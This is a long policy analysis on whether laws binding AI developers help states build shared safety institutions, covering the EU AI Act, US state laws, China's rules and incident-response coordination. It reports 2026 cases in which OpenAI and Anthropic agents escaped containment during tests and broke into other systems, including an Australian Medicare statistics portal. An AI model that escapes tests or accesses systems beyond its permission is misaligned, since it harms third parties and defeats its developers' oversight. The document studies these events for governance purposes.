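# Can regulating AI developers build the capacity of states to make and enforce shared safety rules?

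## Limits on developers and the capacity of states to act together

Most law on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) applies to the companies that build it. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets stricter rules on safety testing for higher-risk uses of AI, and companies that break them face fines (Carnegie Endowment, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). A joint body of several states could decide which tests to require, update them as models change, and act against member governments that ignore them. No body with all of these powers exists for advanced AI, and people who work on AI policy disagree about whether laws on companies help states create one.

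Events in 2026 made the disagreement more pressing. OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped containment during an evaluation in July and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on the country's Medicare statistics portal. A government review later found that the agent had reached no sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. Still, an American company's test had affected an Australian government website, and Australia had no say in how the company ran it.

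### Constraint and collective capacity

Constraint-focused regulation means rules whose main effect is to forbid, limit or attach conditions to what developers do. Examples include a ban on some use of AI, a duty to test a model before release, and an order to withdraw one. In June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached), to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Biometric Update reports that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) write in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the government used export controls and that informal negotiations ended the restriction. One government changed what people worldwide could use, through a procedure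 that gave other governments no part in the decision.

Collective capacity is the ability of several states together to establish facts, make decisions, verify compliance, and enforce and revise shared rules. A group of states can lack this capacity even if every member has a competent national regulator.

The EU AI Act constrains companies, but the member states could adopt it only because they already had the capacity to act together, having spent decades building institutions that legislate for all of them. Most of the world's states share no such institutions, so the European example is hard to copy.

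### Five functions

Air travel is an everyday example of collective capacity. The 1944 Chicago Convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). States *establish shared facts* through accident inquiries. The state where a foreign aircraft has a serious accident must hold an inquiry, admit observers from the state that registered the aircraft and send that state the findings. ICAO's Council, on which a minority of the members sit, *decides* on safety standards by a two-thirds vote. ICAO *verifies* whether each government supervises its airlines properly. Governments can *enforce* the standards by refusing entry to airlines from countries with poor supervision, and ICAO's Assembly can suspend the vote of a state that defaults in a dispute. The Council *revises* the standards by the same two-thirds vote, so states do not have to negotiate a new treaty each time aircraft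 change.

None of this required states to give up their independence. Article 1 of the Convention recognises each state's "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace, and Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard if it notifies ICAO of the difference (text from PacLII, an online archive of Pacific law). ICAO does not inspect companies either. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of a *Foreign Affairs* essay on slowing the AI race, points out that ICAO and its shipping counterpart judge how well governments regulate companies, and rely on national regulators and markets for the pressure. Air safety therefore scores high on deciding and revising, but ICAO's members do most of the enforcing. Other regimes have a different profile. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which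 checks nuclear programmes, as a verifier without enforcement tools of its own; export controls on nuclear goods, for instance, come from states and from a group of supplier countries.

The Carnegie Endowment paper divides the field by purpose instead. It lists four purposes for global AI governance: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing the benefits of AI, and collective security. The five functions are abilities, and states need several of them for almost any of these purposes. An agreement against destabilising uses of AI, for example, would need verification and enforcement, and a standard for testing models would soon be out of date if nobody could revise it.

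### Three meanings of "capacity"

Policy documents use the word "capacity" for at least three things, often without saying which. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published after the first such summit, the signatories promise to develop "public sector capability" and also welcome help for developing countries with "capacity building". The first is about what one government can do at home and the second is aid, so neither gives a group of states a way to make decisions together.

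A single state's capacity to regulate depends on its staff, its legal powers and its access to models. The main recent addition to this capacity is AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), the British institute has won enough trust from frontier developers to test models before release, a level of access that no other independent body has matched. Ramzanali and Lenhart want the US Congress to go further by creating an expert agency that enforces testing and transparency rules. With such an agency, the United States would regulate its companies better and other countries might well be safer, but those countries would have no more say than before. According to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), President Emmanuel Macron of France also spoke about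 national capacity, telling the assembly that countries must be able to audit models themselves and not depend on a few private actors.

Aid can help states test AI systems, but it does not settle who votes on shared rules. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has proposed a Global AI Capacity Development Fund so that countries can test systems under local conditions. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, warned that models perform worse and may be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. Tests in English alone would miss this, so aid for local testing can improve the evidence all states rely on. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained that small states often cannot influence rules that concern them, and a testing laboratory in Barbados would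 not by itself give them that influence. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses the technical assistance of the World Health Organization and the World Trade Organization as models for aid, and proposes a separate hearing mechanism for joint decisions.

### Commitments, standards, laws and treaties

In July 2023 seven leading AI companies made public, voluntary commitments to the Biden administration on safeguards that included security testing. A company that breaks such a commitment may be embarrassed, but the commitment itself gives a regulator no power to fine it.

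A technical standard specifies in detail how to do something, such as how to run a test or what to record about an incident. Standards bodies write them, often with companies taking part. A standard has no legal force unless a law, contract or treaty provides it, but many succeed anyway because users gain by following them. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) cites the internet, whose protocols come from a loose collection of organisations with no central governing body. The comparison is limited because a network that ignores the common protocol cuts itself off, whereas a company that skips a safety test saves money and may reach the market earlier.

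A national law binds the people and companies under a state's authority, and the state enforces it through courts and penalties. An EU regulation works the same way across all member states. Treaties bind only the states that join them, and usually reach companies only once those states have written the terms into their own law. The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention on AI is a binding treaty of this kind. A framework convention typically sets out general duties and procedures and leaves the details to later agreements.

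The same standard can bind a company in one country and only advise it in the next, because its legal force depends on the national law that refers to it. One legislature may require developers to pass a test, a second may recommend it, and a third may not mention it. Such differences already exist. In a comparison summarised by Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University found a voluntary federal process in the United States alongside binding duties under California law and the EU AI Act. A system that a company builds in one country, hosts in another and sells worldwide is subject to different rules in each.

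An international body's legal form does not reliably show how much force it has in practice. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, began in 1989 as a short paragraph in a G7 summit declaration. It has no treaty, but by Trager's count about 200 jurisdictions have committed themselves to its standards. It publishes lists of countries whose laws fall short, and banks often stop dealing with the countries on its blacklist because a mistake there can cost them billions in fines. The fines come from national law, which suggests that a joint body with no legal power of its own can still be strong if its members back its judgements with penalties.

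### From Bletchley to late 2026

Diplomacy on the safety of advanced AI can be dated fairly clearly to 1 and 2 November 2023, when the UK hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and for each country to make its own "risk-based policies", which might differ with national circumstances. The Declaration is not binding. A statement to the UK Parliament listed two other results of the summit, a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the first AI safety institute.

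The organisers planned a series of summits from the start, with South Korea and France as the next hosts, according to SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023). At the Seoul summit in May 2024, frontier developers made joint commitments on safety assessments and capability thresholds, the defined levels of model ability at which an agreed duty applies. Paris hosted the next summit in February 2025, and New Delhi hosted one in February 2026.

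Other forums developed alongside the summits. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Global Digital Compact, which set up a scientific panel on AI. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. That month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders published the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the call is not binding and creates no agency. The next day Guterres asked the General Assembly for a multilateral framework with independent oversight, and President Donald Trump told it that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the 23rd the heads of major AI companies urged countries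 at the UN to cooperate on safety standards, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards* (2026), which cites the Associated Press. The United States and China then agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On the 26th Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, and by the end of the month Trump and a group of technology executives had signed the White House Accord, an agreement mainly on self-regulation.

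In November Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety, where Guterres asked member states to establish his framework by the following year (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). The General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December 2026, ahead of a second Global Dialogue in May 2027.

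### The question in dispute

Those who would start with limits on developers can point to how international regimes work. ICAO judges governments by how well they regulate, which it cannot do if a government has no rules and no regulator. The IAEA depends on states to act on what it finds. On this view, national law comes first because it produces the inspectors, incident reports and legal penalties that any joint body would later need, and it can do so while diplomats are still negotiating a charter. Kerry and colleagues likewise consider it premature to consolidate AI governance in one place and prefer many overlapping efforts that can adapt as the technology changes.

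Some doubt that the most important limits need an agreement at all. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held their models back, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, so the United States could regulate alone without necessarily losing its lead. The article concedes that the estimate is uncertain. The estimate also covers only how far behind Chinese developers would be. A slower Chinese developer would still have no duty to test its models, and no other state would gain a right to check whether it had.

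The opposing case is that a law that fines developers contains no procedure by which another government can object, vote or inspect, and passing a hundred such laws would not create one. Each government also has a reason to go easy on its own industry. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) predicts for national AI rules the same race to the bottom that globalisation brought to labour standards, and the Carnegie paper found an early sign of it in China, where officials had already relaxed some rules for fear of stifling their companies. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also under constraint. That confidence has to come from shared warning signs and checks, which no state can supply alone. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*,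 reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, argued at the UN that it is too late to ask for a pause, and that institutions able to set safeguards and standards would help more.

Both sides may be too hopeful. *The Tragedy of Productivity* is as pessimistic about treaties as about national law, because no world authority can enforce them and nobody can verify compliance. There is indeed no world authority, but international rules for aviation and banking have operated without one for decades. The paper assumes that compliance can't be verified, yet governments regard inspections of nuclear and chemical weapons programmes as indispensable, even if enforcement has faltered when relations between the major powers were bad. Whether anyone could inspect AI development as well as a nuclear plant is an open technical question.

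The two camps agree more on some of the five functions than on others. A national law that makes developers report incidents and submit to tests will produce information and people trained to check it, and other states could use both if the first state chose to share them. Joint decisions and enforcement against a government are harder to achieve through national law, because they require states to accept obligations to one another, and no parliament can impose those on a foreign state. The camps disagree about whether governments that have learned to regulate their own developers become more willing to accept such obligations or treat their own laws as a reason to delay.

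## What laws on AI developers have built so far

Most of the laws whose results could settle this disagreement are new. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, the versatile models behind chatbots and agents, have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. California's main law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026, and New York's follows in January 2027. All of these laws aim to control companies, but they differ in how much they produce that other governments could use.

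### A regulator for 27 countries

National authorities usually enforce the EU's product rules, and they supervise most AI systems other than general-purpose models. But according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, through the AI Office, a department it launched in June 2024. If a national regulator needs a developer's documents for its own work, it can ask the AI Office to request them on its behalf, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The member states have therefore given one body an authority over developers that none of them holds alone, and each can benefit from what that body finds out.

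Governments keep some influence through the AI Board, which has one representative from each member state. The Board advises the Commission and helps national authorities apply the law consistently, but it cannot fine companies.

The European Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026 to give technical advice for two-year terms, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel can issue a *qualified alert*, a formal warning to the AI Office about a systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. It also advises on evaluation methods and supervision across borders, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission can appoint panel members or other outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so the panel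 also gives 27 countries a small shared pool of auditors.

The law sets two tiers of duties for developers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also run adversarial tests (organised attempts to find weaknesses), reduce the risks they find, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Releasing a model under an open licence does not exempt its provider from the second tier (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

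Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, though the safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, and Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Because the Code is not legislation, officials and experts can update its technical detail without amending the Act. EU states can also revise the Act together, and have done so both to postpone duties and to add them. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), a package of amendments delayed the rules for most high-risk systems until December 2027 and banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their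 consent.

For the first year, the Commission could not punish developers who ignored their duties. In August 2026 it gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), published shortly before the change. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. An order to take a model off the market could cost a company more than a fine. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive quoted in *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (Help Net Security, 2026), expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year of enforcement.

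The AI Office can learn about breaches in several ways. Engineers and contractors can use a secure inbox to report breaches and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Companies that build on another firm's model can complain about that firm to the Commission. The public also has a complaint tool, but Help Net Security notes that it does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. For the most advanced models, then, the office depends on insiders, business customers and developers.

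The number of trained officials is growing slowly. The European AI Office had more than 100 staff a year after its launch, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. An undated European Commission page lists more than 125, in six units. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that recruitment was so slow that candidates took other jobs while they waited. The office can hire only EU citizens, and Britain's AI safety institute has been able to pay more than normal civil service rates. The office also buys outside expertise, and one of its tenders included a contract for evaluating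 the safety of AI agents. Forty people are few for the job, but the smaller member states would struggle to hire even that many specialists.

### The first cases

The AI Office used its new powers within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests for information. In one, the office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48 reports that the office contacted some Chinese companies.

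Lawyers describe these requests differently. Mondaq dates them to 29 August and calls them legally binding. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August and says they are titled "Simple request for information". The title matters because, for some AI systems that the office supervises, a company may decline to answer a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives false or misleading information. Mondaq explains that for general-purpose models, Article 91 lets the Commission require the documents, and the Commission can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient.

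The incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations soon became the main case. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. The Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In November, Virkkunen said her officials had sent both companies further questions the previous Friday, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

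In early December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Any proceedings would have to settle whether the Act covers the incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagreed about the Act's reach. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting round the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument fails, the EU will have strong powers over models on sale but weak powers over the laboratories where the summer's incidents began.

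Enforcement in this case could also improve contact between regulators while damaging relations between their governments. The AI Office is questioning American companies about events that other governments are also looking into, and Virkkunen said that several US states had begun investigations. Officials working on the same facts have a reason to talk to each other. However, Bloomberg warns that formal proceedings could increase tension with the United States, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

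### What the EU can ask of a foreign developer

A developer based outside the EU falls under the AI Act once it offers a model there. Under Article 54 it must normally appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps its documents available for the AI Office. A foreign company that never enters the EU market has no such duty. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways to govern AI models after training, finds the same limit on all domestic rules, among which it counts the AI Act. It judges that a single jurisdiction could use 16 of the 20 governance mechanisms it examines. It rates domestic regulators strongest at enforcement and multilateral bodies strongest at verification. The EU fits that pattern, because its officials can punish a company that sells to Europeans but have no right to inspect a laboratory in a country that has not agreed to inspections.

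Under Article 78 of the EU AI Act, the Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators in other countries if the two sides have an arrangement that protects confidentiality. They are not required to share anything, and each arrangement must be negotiated separately. Once an arrangement is in place, the Commission could lawfully share a report from OpenAI with regulators in Australia or Japan without a new European law.

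### American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

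Large developers must send the emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in models they use only internally. This goes further than the EU rules and gives the state some information about systems that are not on sale. But most incidents that count as critical involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so if an agent breaks into another company's servers and hurts nobody, the break-in may not qualify.

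SB 53 defines the developers it covers by computing power and revenue, not headquarters location. In principle, a large Chinese or French company that offers its model in California has the same duties as one in San Francisco. But the evidence is harder to share than under EU law. California's officials may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law does not list foreign governments. Like the public, those governments can read the anonymised annual summary that the emergency office must publish from 2027.

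New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's model but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also sets up a dedicated office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. That department already supervises branches of foreign banks, so its staff have some experience of working with regulators abroad. The new office could learn from them, but it would still need permission to share a developer's confidential report with those regulators.

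Neither law requires an outside audit for every frontier model. Two California bills from 2025 tried to address the shortage of auditors. SB 813, as first introduced, would let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would give certified developers some protection in court. AB 1405 would require auditors of AI systems to enrol with a state agency, which would publish a register and take complaints about misconduct. Governments outside California could also consult the register when looking for a competent auditor. Certification that protects companies from lawsuits is riskier, because a private certifier that wants customers has a reason to be lenient.

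The US Constitution bars all of these states, and Illinois with its related SB 315, from making treaties, and requires them to get Congress's consent for binding agreements with foreign powers. States can still make looser arrangements. California has linked its carbon market to Quebec's since 2014, and a federal court rejected the first Trump administration's challenge to the link. A state could perhaps exchange AI incident reports with a foreign regulator in a similar way, but SB 53 contains no procedure for doing so.

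### China's provider rules

China regulates AI services through targeted measures. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists rules on generative AI services, the labelling of generated content, human-like interaction and agents. The 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services for the public in mainland China. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment, and their providers must file details of their algorithms with the authorities. During an inspection, a provider must explain where its training data came from and how its algorithm works.

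These powers give Chinese officials a lot of information about models, as well as practice in examining them. Like the AI Act, the measures exclude research that has not led to a public service. They also apply to foreign providers, though with blunter tools than the EU has. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the internet regulator can have other bodies block it, but it has less power to make the developer hand over documents.

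China's system is weakest at sharing information with other states. Officials who inspect providers must keep business secrets confidential, and under China's Data Security Law, companies may not give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese developer that received a request from the AI Office could therefore need Beijing's permission before it answered in full. The 2023 measures encourage international exchange on generative AI, but the government decides case by case what to exchange. China has built a good deal of national capacity through its laws, but other states can use it only if the Chinese government agrees.

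### The White House Accord

The US federal government has no comparable statute. Its main step in 2026 was the Accord that Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, have an external auditor and give a board committee responsibility for safety. The Associated Press reported that Trump would appoint someone to oversee the arrangement.

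Critics are right that the Accord places no legal obligation on anyone, because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. Still, if six of the largest AI companies hire external auditors, the auditing profession will grow, and regulators elsewhere could later use the same people. But governments learn nothing from an auditor who reports only to a company's board. The Accord also has no equivalent of SB 53's penalty for developers that hide a critical incident.

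### The coordination gap

All of these rules focus on what a developer should do before something goes wrong, with a duty to report afterwards. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) criticises this emphasis, mainly in the safety policies that frontier developers write for themselves. These policies set out which tests a model must pass and which safeguards it needs at each level of ability. He considers such requirements useful, but they mostly govern decisions inside one company. When prevention fails, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments must also act, and none of them knows what the others plan to do.

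He explains the gap with a standard argument about public goods. Everyone benefits if society is ready for an AI emergency, but the burden falls on those who slow down, restrict a product or pay for staff on standby. Each actor therefore does less than would be best for all. Companies also like to keep their plans vague, because a published trigger limits their freedom when competitors are close behind. He also cites experimental research on climate cooperation. When players did not know the threshold for catastrophe, they stopped contributing enough to avoid it, even though they understood the danger and preferred to cooperate.

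Other fields have dealt with parts of this problem. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. The IAEA provides a common scale for nuclear incidents, so governments do not have to argue about terms during an emergency. In the United States, designated agencies bring together the operators of each type of critical infrastructure. Mengesha thinks AI is harder because its failures are difficult to classify. For example, a model might copy itself to an outside server but fail to improve itself further, and no one has agreed how serious that would be or who should respond.

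He proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would maintain. An independent panel with rotating members would first choose a set of scenarios and specify the harm each could cause. Frontier developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file "if-then" plans for them. Each plan would state what triggers action, what the organisation would do and what resources it has set aside. The filings would be dated and follow a standard format, making them comparable and making it harder to rewrite a promise later.

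The authority next compares the plans to find gaps and overlaps. For example, an agent might escape from a test and enter another company's servers. The developer's plan might cover shutting the agent down but not whom to call. The cloud provider might be waiting for a request from the police, while the police expect the developer to contact the victim. Each plan looks sensible on its own, so the gap shows up only when someone reads them together. The authority would point it out and suggest a change, and the participants would then rehearse the scenario. Lessons from exercises and real incidents would be used to update the set of scenarios.

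Mengesha would reward good plans with lighter regulation, access to public compute or eligibility for government contracts. Participants could also post a bond, which they would lose if a declared trigger occurred and they failed to act. The scenarios could be widely available while the plans stayed restricted, since a detailed plan could help an attacker.

He acknowledges that the panel might choose the wrong scenarios, or that companies might influence its choices. Organisations could also file impressive plans that they cannot carry out, and everyone might feel safer than they are. He considers worldwide coordination with binding enforcement unrealistic for now, so he would begin with national registries, agreements between two countries or pilots in single sectors, and keep their procedures compatible so they could connect later. The minimum version needs a set of scenarios, willing participants,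 a reviewing body and regular exercises.

### The EU as a test of the argument

The EU's handling of the agent incidents supports much of Mengesha's diagnosis. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. In November, about four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission was asking how many incidents had happened and which were in Europe. The duty to report had produced separate reports that nobody had combined into an overall account.

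A registry might have helped officials count escapes as reports arrived, if developers had agreed beforehand which escapes to report, in what form and to whom. But Virkkunen said that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. A plan for responding to escapes is of no use until someone notices one, so monitoring has to improve first. Monitoring is a preventive duty, the kind that Mengesha thinks already gets most of the attention.

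The same case also counts against sharply dividing prevention from response. The Commission could demand answers from OpenAI and Anthropic only because a law that constrains developers gave it the authority. That law also provides for incident reports, expert alerts and recalls, which are tools for responding when prevention has failed. EU officials had to follow up even where reporting was compulsory, which counts against Mengesha's suggestion that transparency without legal commitment may be enough to improve coordination substantially. A registry would probably work better as an extension of a regulator's legal powers than as a separate voluntary scheme.

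The AI Act leaves a larger gap outside the EU. When an OpenAI agent reached the Australian Medicare portal, the Act did not require the Commission to warn Australia about the risk or entitle Australia to see what OpenAI had told the Commission. Article 78 would allow them to exchange information under a suitable arrangement. If the EU and Australia shared a registry, they could agree in advance when to use that provision.

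### What the 2026 governance index measures

The World Internet Conference report allows a rough check on whether this pattern holds elsewhere. Its researchers, led by Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness, as of 31 August 2026. They placed each country in one of five tiers on each indicator and counted the top two as "relatively stable arrangements". Countries reached those tiers in 51% of assessments of institutions and organisation, but in only 27% of those on accountability. Sixteen countries had stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, but only six had them for reporting incidents and near misses, and seven for sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders.

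These figures fit Mengesha's view that governments have adopted rules faster than they have built ways to respond together. But the figures come from public documents, so they would not include a confidential channel between two security agencies. The study covers countries chosen partly by how much information was available. It also credits EU regulations to France, Germany and Italy individually and does not assess the EU itself, which hides the one case where states share a regulator.

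The index records whether each country has taken part in AI-related joint investigations, enforcement assistance or information cooperation with other countries since 2024, but the report gives no separate result for this item. It publishes only a combined figure for mutual recognition of certificates, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement, on which fewer than 30% of the 24 countries had stable arrangements. Under the scoring rules, a country could reach the top two tiers only if it satisfied the cooperation item and had also issued a ruling or decision on a foreign AI provider, so at most seven countries had done both and had the other required arrangements. Countries that had cooperated but issued no such decision are in a lower tier, and the published figures do not separate them from the others there. Because exchanging information is enough to satisfy the item, even the countries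 at the top may never have carried out a joint investigation.

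## Whether national rules add up to shared ones

The World Internet Conference index suggests that countries find it easier to set safety standards at home than to work together across borders. Optimists would say that national regulators are new and will cooperate once they have found their feet. Pessimists think that national rules, however many countries pass them, never turn into shared ones by themselves. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion that serves as a fourth:

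1. Harm from advanced AI crosses borders, so a country's safety depends partly on developers elsewhere.
2. A state or company that restrains itself alone loses ground to those that do not.
3. National law cannot bind a rival state's developers.
4. States therefore need shared rules, and shared rules need joint institutions.

### Harm that crosses borders

During an internal test early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was looking for information on medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that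 the government gave to parliament in November.

OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It told Australia on 10 September by emailing an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, receives security tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email until the following afternoon. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September.

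So the prime minister's office learned of the break-in 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record the incident and another 29 to send the email, and the last nine passed inside the Australian government. Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long", and OpenAI said it had spent the time after the discovery "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the response "was not good enough". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

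One objection is that the incident did little harm. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", and the portal was an old system holding aggregate statistics, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Australia also seems able to provide much of the remedy itself. It can secure its own websites and apply its computer crime law. It can also make companies report AI incidents, a step the government is considering and OpenAI says it would welcome. Countries deal with most ordinary cross-border hacking through their own police and security agencies.

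Those measures would have shortened part of the delay. A reporting law might have removed most of the 29 days, and better procedures in Canberra most of the nine. Neither would have shortened the 54 days in which OpenAI had apparently not noticed, because noticing sooner takes better monitoring inside a company in San Francisco. The first premise therefore holds in a modest form. Harm from a test in one country can reach another without either government knowing, but the Medicare case gives no reason to expect the harm to be large. Someone who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe can reasonably see the case as a reason to improve website security.

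### Losing ground by holding back

Anthropic is the best-known example for the second premise, because it once promised to hold back even if other developers did not. Its original policy said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees had said the policy bound the company.

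Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge. The policy attributes the change to a collective action problem. The overall risk depends on what all developers do, so if one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

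Anthropic now promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence of a significant lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. Version 3.1, published in April, added that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it appropriate, according to Anthropic (2026), but competitors can rely on that freedom much less than on a promise.

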